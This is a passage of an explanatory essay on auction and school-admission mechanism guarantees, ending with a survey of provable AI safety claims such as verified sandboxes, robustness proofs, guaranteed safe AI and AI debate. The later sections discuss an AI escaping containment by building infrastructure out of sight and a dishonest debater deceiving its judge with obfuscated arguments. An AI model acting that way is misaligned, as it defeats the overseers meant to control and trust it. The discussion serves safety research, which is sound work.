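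The results look like guesswork. The Totalisator Agency Board, a betting agency, bid NZ$401,000 on each of six licences and won one of them for NZ$100,000. United Christian Broadcast won another for NZ$401,000. BCL bid on only one licence and paid NZ$200,000 for it. Milgrom notes that nobody can be certain the licences went to the wrong companies without knowing how much each company valued them. But the bidders could not predict one another's bids, and several would have bid on different licences if they had known the prices.

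The government could have extended Vickrey's rule better by selling all seven licences in one auction, awarding them to the seven highest bids, and charging every winner the eighth-highest bid. A company that wanted one licence could then have bid what a licence was worth to it, without considering what other companies would bid.

### Combinatorial clock auctions

Governments have also tried to bring Vickrey's guarantee to auctions where companies want combinations of licences. In the "clock" phase of a combinatorial clock auction, the auctioneer announces rising prices for each type of spectrum, and companies say which package they want at those prices. In a supplementary round, they submit sealed bids for as many packages as they like, within limits set by their earlier requests. The auctioneer then picks the combination of bids with the highest total value. Each winner pays roughly the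 smallest amount that would have won the same package.

Levin and Skrzypacz call the format essentially a dynamic Vickrey auction. Companies bid on whole packages, which removes the exposure problem. Switzerland used the format in 2012 to sell all its mobile frequencies at once. *Results of the auction of all mobile radio frequencies in Switzerland* (2012), by the Swiss regulator ComCom, says that the pricing rule gives bidders an incentive "not to bid strategically".

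| Company | Spectrum won | Price in Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 160 MHz | 154.7 million |
| Sunrise | 160 MHz | 481.7 million |
| Swisscom | 255 MHz | 359.8 million |

Sunrise paid 122 million francs more than Swisscom and got less spectrum. It won more than Swisscom only in the paired channels of the 2.6 GHz band, where it got one extra block with a minimum price of 8.3 million francs. It also paid three times as much as Orange for the same total amount of spectrum, although Sunrise's share included more of the valuable 900 MHz band.

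#### How honest bids can produce unequal prices

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, are bidding for two identical blocks. Alpha values one block at 10 and the pair at 17. Beta values one at 12 and the pair at 13. The best allocation gives them one each, for a total value of 22. Under Vickrey pricing, each company pays what its presence costs the other. Without Alpha, Beta would have won both blocks, which it values at 1 more than a single block, so Alpha pays 1. Without Beta, Alpha would have won both, which it values at 7 more than a single block, so Beta pays 7.

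Both companies bid honestly and got identical blocks, but Beta paid seven times as much. The theorem guarantees an efficient allocation and no gain from lying, but not equal prices for equal goods. The Swiss result could have come about this way, and if so, every guarantee held. Swissinfo reported that all three companies said they were satisfied.

#### Rivalry

Alpha can also raise Beta's price. If Alpha raises its bid for the pair from 17 to 21, the auctioneer still gives each company one block, because 21 is less than 22. Alpha still pays 1, but Beta now pays 11 instead of 7.

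The lie does not contradict strategy-proofness, because Alpha gains no money or spectrum from it. The theorem assumes that bidders care only about their own spectrum and money. Companies that will compete for the same customers for the next 15 years may well prefer their rivals to pay more, and managers may not want to explain to shareholders why a competitor got a similar package for less.

Overbidding on a package is risky if the company might win it. If Alpha bid above 22, it would win both blocks for 13 and be worse off than before. *Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2016) shows that the clock phase reduces this risk, because limits on later bids can make a company certain that some of its inflated bids will lose. The paper proves that honest bidding is not an equilibrium if companies also want to raise their rivals' costs.

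There is some evidence that companies do this. After an Austrian auction, the regulator said that companies had made many supplementary bids on very large packages. Janssen and Karamychev took the regulator to mean that the companies knew they were unlikely to win these packages and that the bids raised their rivals' prices. The Swiss results don't show whether Sunrise's price had the same cause.

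#### Budgets

The guarantee also assumes that a company can pay up to what a package is worth to it, but boards often limit spending. This hardly matters for a single item, because the company's best bid is its value or its budget, whichever is lower. *Budget Constraints in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen, Karamychev and Kasberger, 2015) proves that when bidders with budgets compete for several items, no single way of bidding is always best.

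In their example, a company values one block at 5.9 and two blocks at 12, but it can spend only 9. It can't bid honestly on two blocks, so it has to choose what to do about the bid for one. It could bid its full value of 5.9, which makes one block look almost as good as two. Or it could bid 2.9, which preserves the true difference between them but makes it more likely to win nothing. Which bid is better depends on what its rivals want, and the example considers two possibilities:

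| Company's bids | Result against the first set of rivals | Result against the second set of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 for one block, 9 for two | One block, gain of 2.9 | One block, gain of 0.4 |
| 2.9 for one block, 9 for two | Two blocks, gain of 4.5 | Nothing |

The company is back to guessing about its rivals, which strategy-proofness was supposed to make unnecessary.

Budgets and rivalry can also combine. In another of their examples, companies that never bid above their budgets pay more for the same package than rivals that risk doing so. If every company bids above its budget, they all owe more than they can afford. ComCom's claim about its pricing rule therefore holds only for companies that have enough money and don't care what their competitors pay. For most bidders in a national phone market, at least one of those conditions is doubtful.

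Switzerland sold its 5G frequencies in 2019. Telecompaper's *Switzerland awards 5G frequencies after eight days of bidding* calls the sale a clock auction. In that sale, Swisscom bought the most spectrum and also paid the most.

### Compared with hearings and lotteries

Defenders of these auctions can argue that earlier ways of assigning licences were worse. The FCC used to hold hearings at which lawyers and lobbyists argued that their clients deserved a free licence, and a single case could take years. In the early 1980s, hundreds of companies applied to offer mobile phone service in some small areas, and Congress let the FCC draw lots instead of holding hearings.

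The lotteries were faster, but applicants needed no qualifications. Hundreds of thousands of applications arrived, many from speculators with no intention of running a phone company. At best, a winner quickly sold the licence to a company that would use it, but some winners kept theirs for years, leaving customers in those areas without service. Milgrom argues that the lotteries also delayed nationwide mobile networks by splitting the country into small pieces. In theory, companies could have combined these pieces by trading licences, but with thousands of licences and hundreds of owners, this took many years.

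The damage from a stray zero was small by comparison, and the FCC repaired it within a couple of rounds. American sales using some version of the multiple-round design have raised more than $100 billion, and sales worldwide more than $300 billion. The main goal of the 1993 law, though, was efficient use of the spectrum, and revenue was secondary. The evidence on efficiency is less direct. The best sign is that very similar licences sell for very similar prices in these auctions, as they should if companies can switch to whichever is cheaper. New Zealand's seven television licences, by contrast, sold for prices ranging from NZ$100,000 to NZ$401,000.

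Milgrom helped to design the auctions, so he is not a neutral judge, and nobody has run the same sale by auction and by lottery to compare them. NextWave's licences also spent years in court, the kind of delay auctions were meant to end. Even so, the lotteries gave out licences without regard to who could use them, and only a very bad auction would do worse. This success owes little to Milgrom's theorem, which he published six years after the first sale and which assumes that companies do not try to influence prices. The FCC got good results mainly by choosing sensible rules and fixing them when they went wrong.

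## Whether outsiders can check that the announced rule was followed

The FCC publishes the high bids after each round, so a company that typed an extra zero could quickly see its mistake. Most participants in matching markets see much less. A family gets a letter naming one school, and a bidder in a sealed auction learns only whether it won and what it owes. If the organiser makes a mistake or favours someone, the people harmed may have no way to tell.

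### An auctioneer who invents a bid

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, asked when bidders can trust an auctioneer who communicates with each of them privately and wants to raise as much money as possible. In a second-price auction with top bids of 10 and 8, the winner should pay 8, but the auctioneer could charge 9 and claim somebody had bid 9. The winner can't see the other bids, and the losers know only that they lost.

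In a sealed second-price auction, the auctioneer can overcharge the winner by overstating the second-highest bid. The winner cannot detect this, because an honest auction with different rival bids could have produced the same price. Akbarpour and Li call this an innocent explanation. A deviation from the announced rules is safe if what each participant observes has an innocent explanation, and an auction is credible if no safe deviation brings the auctioneer more money. The sealed second-price auction is therefore not credible. A sealed first-price auction is credible because winners pay their own bids, so the auctioneer cannot overcharge them unnoticed, and selling to a lower bidder would bring in less.

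Vickrey's theorem remains true, but it helps only bidders who trust the auctioneer. A company that thinks the auctioneer will invent a rival bid just below its own expects to pay almost what it bids, so it should bid less than the licence is worth to it.

### What a stable rule lets a student notice

A school authority isn't trying to raise money, so Sirguiado and Xie adapted the definition. In their model, students know every school's priorities and number of seats, but not one another's lists. The authority has a safe deviation if it can change the assignment so that at least one student does better than under the announced mechanism, while every student still has an innocent explanation for what they see. They call a mechanism credible if it has no safe deviations.

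The earlier three-student market shows how a student can detect favouritism under a stable rule. Deferred acceptance sends student 1 to school a and student 2 to school b, and leaves student 3 unmatched. Suppose an official gives b to student 3 instead and leaves student 2 unmatched. Deferred acceptance never leaves a student unmatched if a school on their list ranks them first. Student 2 listed b, and b ranks student 2 first, so student 2 knows at once that the rule was not followed.

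No other change would work either. Student 1 listed a first and has top priority there, so student 1 would challenge any other assignment. That leaves only b for student 2. The students would catch any wrong assignment even if each saw only their own place.

Boston's old mechanism would give b to student 3, who listed it first. An official could give the seat to student 2 instead, and student 3 couldn't prove that the official broke the rule. For all student 3 knows, student 2 also listed b first, and b ranks student 2 higher. Sirguiado and Xie prove that whenever an authority has a safe deviation from deferred acceptance, it would also have one from Boston's old mechanism, but the reverse is not true. Boston's old mechanism compares priorities only among students who apply to a school in the same round, which gives the authority more ways to explain away a deviation.

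### How much students need to see

In other markets, students can detect a wrong assignment only if they see where others went. Suppose Park School and Quay School have one seat each.

| Student | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| Rosa | Quay, Park |
| Sam | Park, Quay |
| Tess | Quay only |

Park ranks Rosa first, then Sam, then Tess. Quay ranks Sam first, then Tess, then Rosa. Deferred acceptance sends Rosa to Park and Sam to Quay, and leaves Tess without a seat. Suppose an official then lets Rosa and Sam swap, which gives both their first choice. If Tess sees only her own result, she can assume that Sam took the seat at Quay. If she sees the whole assignment, she sees that Quay took Rosa, whom it ranks below Tess, so she knows that no stable rule could have produced it.

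Another well-known mechanism, top trading cycles, would have made this swap openly. Each student points to their favourite remaining school, and each school points to its highest-ranked remaining student. Every student in a closed loop gets the school they point to, and the process repeats. The mechanism is strategy-proof and leaves no mutually beneficial trades, but is not stable.

If the authority announces top trading cycles in this market, it has no safe deviation, even if each student sees only their own place. Rosa's priority at Park guarantees her a seat at one of the two schools, and Sam's priority at Quay does the same for him. The only possible change is to undo their swap, which would help nobody.

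Sirguiado and Xie prove general versions of both results:

- If students see the whole assignment, deferred acceptance is credible, and it is the only stable mechanism that is. It is also strictly more credible than top trading cycles.
- If students see only their own place, the ranking reverses, and top trading cycles is strictly more credible.

Top trading cycles can fail under full disclosure. Suppose Sam wants only Park. Top trading cycles still gives Quay to Rosa and Park to Sam. An official who wants to help Tess could instead give her Quay, send Rosa to Park and leave Sam with nothing. Sam sees Rosa at Park, where she has top priority, and assumes that she wanted it most. Rosa sees Tess at Quay and can assume that Sam wanted neither school. Neither student can tell that these assumptions are wrong.

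When Boston chose between the two mechanisms in 2005, its committee objected that the "behind-the-scenes mechanized trading" in top trading cycles made assignment less transparent, according to *Transparent matching mechanisms* (Möller, 2026). The theorems support this objection only if a city shows families far more than their own assignments. Sirguiado and Xie believe that most systems are closer to showing each family only its own assignment, and suggest that top trading cycles may be the better choice in that case. Limiting how many schools students can list doesn't change how the mechanisms rank on transparency, as long as students can list at least two.

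### Cutoffs instead of names

A city may be unwilling to publish where every child goes to school, but it could publish each school's cutoff, the lowest score that earned a place. Möller shows that students who know their own scores and the cutoffs can together detect any unstable assignment. If a student met the cutoff at a school they prefer to the one they were assigned, the assignment is unstable.

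The authority might try to hide a breach of the rule by publishing a false cutoff. Suppose Sam scored 80 and Tess scored 70, and the authority gives Tess the only seat at a school they both want. If it published a cutoff of 70, Sam would know he had been cheated. A cutoff of 85 would satisfy Sam, but Tess would know she got in with a score below it.

This counts as detection mathematically, but Tess is probably the person least likely to complain. Möller notes that the model doesn't cover bribing participants to hide a deviation. Publishing cutoffs should therefore work well against honest mistakes but less well against favours, unless an independent person checks the cutoffs against the admitted students' scores.

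Partial disclosure has also fallen short in practice. Before 2024, some Chinese universities admitted artistically talented students through a separate scheme and had to publish the names of qualified candidates. Complaints of favouritism continued and were among the reasons China ended the scheme.

### Lotteries and the Washington bypasses

Many school systems break ties in priority by lottery and tell each family only its own number, which removes much of the protection that deferred acceptance offers. If a school admits a child from the same priority group as yours, you can't tell whether that child had a better number. Sirguiado and Xie show that deferred acceptance isn't credible when lottery numbers are private, even if families see the whole assignment. They recommend that authorities disclose enough about the draw for students to verify their places.

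Their example of deliberate favouritism is Washington, D.C., where school officials approved seven requests from politically connected families in 2015 to bypass the public-school lottery. The Washington Post reported this in May 2017. Later that year the new schools chancellor bypassed the lottery to place his daughter, and in February 2018 the Post reported that the deputy mayor who had allowed it had resigned.

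The lottery's program may have worked correctly in both years, but the officials placed these children outside it, so no guarantee about the lottery covered those seats. A family that wanted one of the schools and saw the chancellor's daughter there could not have proved that she had bypassed the lottery, because she might have won the seat with a good lottery number.

### A stable assignment that is not the promised one

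Sirguiado and Xie count a deviation only if it helps some student. Möller drops that condition and calls a mechanism transparent if participants would detect any deviation from it. Deferred acceptance rarely meets this standard, even if everyone sees the whole assignment. Möller proves that a deviation from deferred acceptance is undetectable exactly when it always produces stable assignments.

Suppose three schools, Red, Blue and Green, have one seat each. Uma's first choice is Red and her second is Blue, while Vic's first choice is Blue and his second is Red. Wes's first choice is Green, which ranks him first. Red ranks Vic, then Wes, then Uma. Blue ranks Uma, then Wes, then Vic. Deferred acceptance gives all three students their first choices. If the authority swaps Uma and Vic, each gets their second choice, but each sees that the student in the seat they wanted has higher priority there,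 so the assignment is stable and nobody can object.

The American residency match had a similar problem. In 1995 the NRMP faced claims that it had broken a promise to use a mechanism that applicants could not manipulate, and Roth and Peranson later verified the claims. The algorithm at the time still had hospitals make the offers. When no couples apply together, that version of deferred acceptance also produces a stable matching, so someone had to examine the algorithm to find out which side made the offers. Applicants could not have detected this from the results, even if they had seen every placement and every hospital's ranking.

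Deferred acceptance is fully transparent only if all schools rank students in the same order, so that students in effect choose in turn. Efficient mechanisms have a similar limit. Under top trading cycles, the authority can skip a trade that two students both want, and each will assume that the other preferred not to trade. The two would have to compare their lists to notice the missed trade, whereas a student can spot instability alone.

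Hakimov and Raghavan, in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish between a student's doubt that the authority computed their place correctly and the doubt that it used the promised procedure at all. Students can check their own place using either cutoffs or a procedure in which they name one school at a time and learn the result before naming another. To rule out that the authority used a different procedure, they need both. In an abstract for a talk on the research, Hakimov explains that the combination works even against a corrupt designer who switches the mechanism or gives students false information.

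Hakimov and Raghavan report strong support for these solutions in a laboratory experiment. However, if a city had students apply to one school at a time under deferred acceptance to prove that it had followed the announced rule, it would weaken strategy-proofness.

### How many people it takes to prove a deviation

A student who can't prove alone that an assignment is wrong might be able to by pooling information with other applicants about their own lists, scores and places. In *Auditability in School Choice*, Grigoryan and Möller define a mechanism's auditability index as the smallest number n such that, whenever an assignment is wrong, some group of at most n applicants can expose it.

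Boston's old mechanism has an index of two. If the authority changes the assignment, some student loses a seat to another who either ranked that school lower or ranked it equally high but had lower priority. If these two students compare their applications, they can see that the authority didn't follow the mechanism.

For deferred acceptance, the index equals the total number of applicants. Uma and Vic can compare notes and find that each wanted the other's place, but they can't tell whether the rule was broken without knowing Wes's list. If Wes had listed Red first, he would have displaced Uma there. Uma would then have displaced Vic at Blue, Vic would have displaced Wes at Red, and Wes would have gone to Green. This is the same assignment that the swap produces. In a larger market built the same way, any missing applicant's list could make the outcome consistent with the rule.

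Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, find the same contrast in auctions. When the winner pays their own bid, two bidders can expose any departure from the rules. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the auctioneer can overcharge the winner by inventing a bid. Exposing this may take all the bidders, since any absent bidder might have made that bid.

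The index affects what an auditor can prove with incomplete records. Two people's applications are enough to prove any deviation from Boston's old mechanism, and an auditor who sees a random half of the applications has about a one-in-four chance of seeing both. Under deferred acceptance, an auditor with 99 percent of the records could still be unable to prove some deviations. A court case about deferred acceptance might likewise require everyone's private information instead of two people's.

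These results differ from those of Sirguiado and Xie, who rank deferred acceptance above Boston's old mechanism, because the two pairs of economists ask different questions. Sirguiado and Xie ask whether an authority can favour someone without any student being able to detect it alone, and they assume that students know everyone's priority. Grigoryan and Möller consider every possible error, including those that help no student. They let applicants work together but assume that each knows only their own scores. A city worried about favours should give more weight to Sirguiado and Xie's ranking, and an auditor with patchy records should give more to Grigoryan and Möller's.

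The high index for deferred acceptance is also a worst-case figure. Grigoryan and Möller prove that two people's information is enough to detect a deviation whenever the correct result is the only stable assignment. Large markets with short preference lists tend to have very few stable assignments, so the hardest cases may be uncommon. An auditor with complete records could detect any deviation by rerunning the algorithm.

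### Who found the failures

Audits sometimes catch violations. Grigoryan and Möller report that the inspector general of Chicago's school board examined more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed the audit. Some principals didn't know the rules, and others knowingly broke them. One had improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew. Theorems about the admission rules couldn't protect the children these principals turned away, because the principals had bypassed those rules.

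| Failure | Who found it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Too many offers on Parcoursup | Ministry staff, in a routine check | Less than a day |
| Mixed-up interview marks in Britain, 2018 | Candidates, by one account | About a week after offers |
| Wrong rankings at New York's Lab School | Parents | The same spring |
| Straight-line distances in Gothenburg | Headteachers and the software's developers | Known before placements; auditors confirmed it about a year later |
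| Improper admissions in Chicago | The inspector general | About a year |
| Wrong grades at Boston's exam schools | A student's tutor | About a year and a half |
| Washington lottery bypasses of 2015 | The Washington Post, from a secret report | About two years to become public |
| Boston's seat order | Economists who advised the city | About seven years |

People found failures fastest when they could compare the result with a record they trusted, such as a mark sheet or a list of capacities. The problem with Boston's seat order took longest to find because families had nothing to compare it with. This list of failures is biased towards those that someone could find, since a deviation that nobody could detect would never appear on it.

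### What these checks miss

Most of these theorems concern whether the authority followed its rule, assuming the priorities are correct. That assumption failed at Boston's exam schools. The schools ranked everyone by one score, which makes deferred acceptance transparent in Möller's sense, yet the wrong grades stayed in use for two admission rounds. Möller's theorem assumes that students know the true scores, but the district had converted the grades itself.

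Publishing cutoffs would help students who know their correct score spot errors. In the earlier example, Ines scored 92, but a clerk recorded 85, and First School admitted Jo with 90. If the school published a cutoff of 90, Ines could tell that something was wrong. If she knew only the recorded 85, she would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

False claims by other applicants are harder to spot. If student 2 pretends to have a sibling at school a, student 1 sees a rival with apparently higher priority and has no reason to object. Bansal and colleagues distinguish auditability, which concerns whether applicants can check the clearinghouse, from their own procedure, in which the clearinghouse checks the applicants. A city needs both checks. In Vienna, for instance, temporary address registrations around school enrolment have raised doubts about whether admissions are fair, and publishing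 the assignment would not show which addresses were real.

Boston's neighbourhood priority would have passed every test of credibility or transparency, because the program carried out its rule exactly. But publishing separate cutoffs for each kind of seat might have revealed the flaw. In the 100-seat example, filling the priority seats first produces lottery cutoffs of 99 for those seats and 100 for the open ones. Any parent could have seen from two cutoffs so close together that living nearby gave almost no advantage. If the school had filled the open seats first, the cutoffs would have been 149 for the priority seats and 50 for the open ones.

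## What provable safety claims about AI assert

Families checking a school match often have to trust the authority about which program it ran. A machine-checked proof about software requires less trust, because anyone who has the program, the specification and the proof can run the checker again. But people who call an AI system provably safe may mean four different things, and the theorems behind them cover different parts of the system.

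| Claim | What the theorem covers | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software around an AI system | Every run of one particular program | The specification is right, and the hardware and operating system behave as modelled |
| Robustness bounds | A neural network's answers to all inputs close to a given one | The original answer was right, and only small changes matter |
| Guaranteed safe AI | An AI system's behaviour inside a mathematical model of its surroundings | The model includes everything relevant, and the specification captures harm |
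| Debate | The winner when two AI systems argue as well as possible | Training produces such debaters, and the judge gets small questions right |

### Verified software around an AI system

The most mature of these claims is about the conventional software used to restrict an AI system, rather than the AI itself. Engineers can run the AI inside this software and prove, for example, that no code inside a sealed area can write to a file outside it. The theorem doesn't cover the quality of the AI's advice, but it holds however clever the AI is, provided that the computer behaves as modelled and nobody gives the AI another way out.

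Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported a much larger effort, in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

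The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB, not only those a fuzz test tries, and establish that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proof checker Rocq checked each proof. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

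EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of these proofs. The theorems cover 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. They apply to single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a model of Linux. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof covers the patched code, so it doesn't help anyone still using the old version. A library could also return wrong results without crashing and still satisfy the theorem, unless one of the test's assertions caught the error. For the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard.

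Other teams soon published proofs for more common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, described a proof covering a whole Linux process on x86, which is far more widely used than RISC-V. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the unmodified machine code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. That is far less to trust than 6.5 million lines, but it is still as long as a book, and a mistake in it could go unnoticed.

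### Bounds on a neural network's answers

Changes too small for a person to see can make a neural network misclassify an image. A robustness proof rules this out for every image within a stated distance of a particular one.

A simple way to prove it is to track the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a network reads two numbers, x and y, and its score for "stop sign" exceeds its score for "speed limit" by max(0, 3x − 2y) − 1. The actual image has x = 0.8 and y = 0.3, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The smallest possible value of 3x − 2y is 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.3. The "stop sign" score is therefore higher by at least 0.3, and no permitted change can alter the answer. Verifiers do the same for networks with many thousands of such steps, but the ranges they compute grow looser at every layer, so they often fail to prove a true statement.

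Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) presented a method that works on larger networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, with p above one half, then no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this limit is about 1.16. Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

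For 49 percent of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method gave a correct answer that provably would not change if the image were altered by less than 0.5. Each colour value runs from 0 to 1, so changing a single value by half its range reaches that limit. A sticker on a stop sign changes the image far more. The theorem also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a network can be provably robust even when it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

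### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal tries to cover consequences in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components:

- A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
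- A verifier produces the assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose a warehouse robot begins to brake whenever a person comes within four metres. It needs one second to stop and travels one metre in that time. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while moving, and in the world model nobody moves faster than two metres per second. The gap can shrink by at most three metres before the robot stops, so the robot meets the specification. If the model also includes a sensor that misses one person in a million, the guarantee is only that the risk of such contact is at most one in a million per encounter.

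A child who runs at four metres per second can close the gap before the robot stops. The proof would still be valid for the modelled warehouse, but not for the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include all relevant effects and to make cautious assumptions, such as that anyone might sprint. Such assumptions make the guarantee more likely to hold in the real warehouse, but they also make the robot slower.

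#### The proponents' case

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. Testing can't establish how a system more intelligent than its testers will behave. But no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that an AGI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so people can guarantee that its actions are safe without explaining its reasoning. They could require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends.

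This plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, made the same point about software, arguing that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a small, trusted checker will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again. In the comments on a sceptic's post, Omohundro argued that engineers can design systems from the start to be verifiable, so critics are wrong to object that nobody can verify arbitrary programs. He also reported there that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

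That forecast has come true. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A shortage of people who can write proofs is no longer a good reason to dismiss the programme.

#### The sceptics' case

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) objects mainly to the world model. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, but people have no complete set of symbolic rules for a city or a human body. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification of the software would leave the other four-fifths.

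His hardest case is a machine that makes DNA. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data about the body, and in 2024 a map of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

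A commenter on Dickson's post called this a straw man, correctly noting that the proponents had proposed a narrower property, that a synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Narrowing the property makes it provable, because a machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could verify the program that does this. But the guarantee would cover only pathogens similar enough to those on the list, and much of the worry about advanced AI is that it might design new ones.

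Another commenter on the post saw a similar gap in software. A programmer can prove that a program resists attack, because the specification describes what that program should do. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the proof would need a model of every system the program might reach. Omohundro proposed verifying the other systems too, so that software and hardware everywhere can withstand a hostile AI. A commenter replied that such an AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro conceded that this problem is "potentially huge" and that the period before everyone adopts verified infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

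Young objects in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simple versions of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because software tools routinely solve many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and Omohundro's point about designing systems for verification applies here too. Dickson's objection is more serious, because faster theorem proving does not help show that a world model is true.

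Some researchers hope that AI systems can learn suitable models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version, measure the error between the two, and verify their plans on the symbolic version. That controls one source of error, but the predictive model may still be wrong about the world. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't make such a model safe, because mistakes in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions.

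#### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The largest test of the idea was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, designed it. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks each output before it takes effect.

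ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems. It put the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof instead. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply most of the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann took over from him as director, and he stayed on as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, she writes that the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

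ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

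ARIA has therefore moved from guarantees about the world towards verified software, at least for now. It stopped before running the demonstration that might have failed, so the move isn't evidence that guaranteed safe AI can't work. But it does suggest that the approach was too slow to become a condition for releasing powerful AI.

Ammann's thesis also accepts much of what the sceptics say about specifications. As AI takes over the work of proof, she writes, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and audit. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whose preferences count, the kind of decision that Boston's School Committee left to its programmers. She adds that anyone who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to believe that it is about the system actually in use.

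Ammann thinks a direct safety proof may not be feasible for neural networks that control physical equipment. The programme hopes to use certificates instead, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. One example is a quantity that must fall at every step until the system reaches a safe state, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. AI can search for such a quantity, and a simple program can check it against the model of the equipment.

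### Debate

Debate is meant to help people judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who rewards the more convincing system.

A long addition shows why this could help. Suppose one debater gives a false total for a list of about a million numbers. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the claimed total, at least one of them must be false, so the opponent picks that half and asks again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to look up that number to find out who was lying.

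The paper proved a general version in complexity theory. A judge who can do only a moderate amount of computation can settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose correct answers have short proofs, by checking one AI's written argument. If two AIs debate optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP.

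The theorem is about optimal play, which might require an impossible amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces this requirement by giving protocols in which an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation to win, even against a dishonest debater with vastly more.

A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the false step, so the judge has no reason to reject it. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses it with a protocol in which one debater splits a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. An honest debater can win under this protocol with about as much computation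 as its opponent uses, but only if the main claim doesn't depend on very small changes in those estimates. Nobody knows how many important questions meet that condition.

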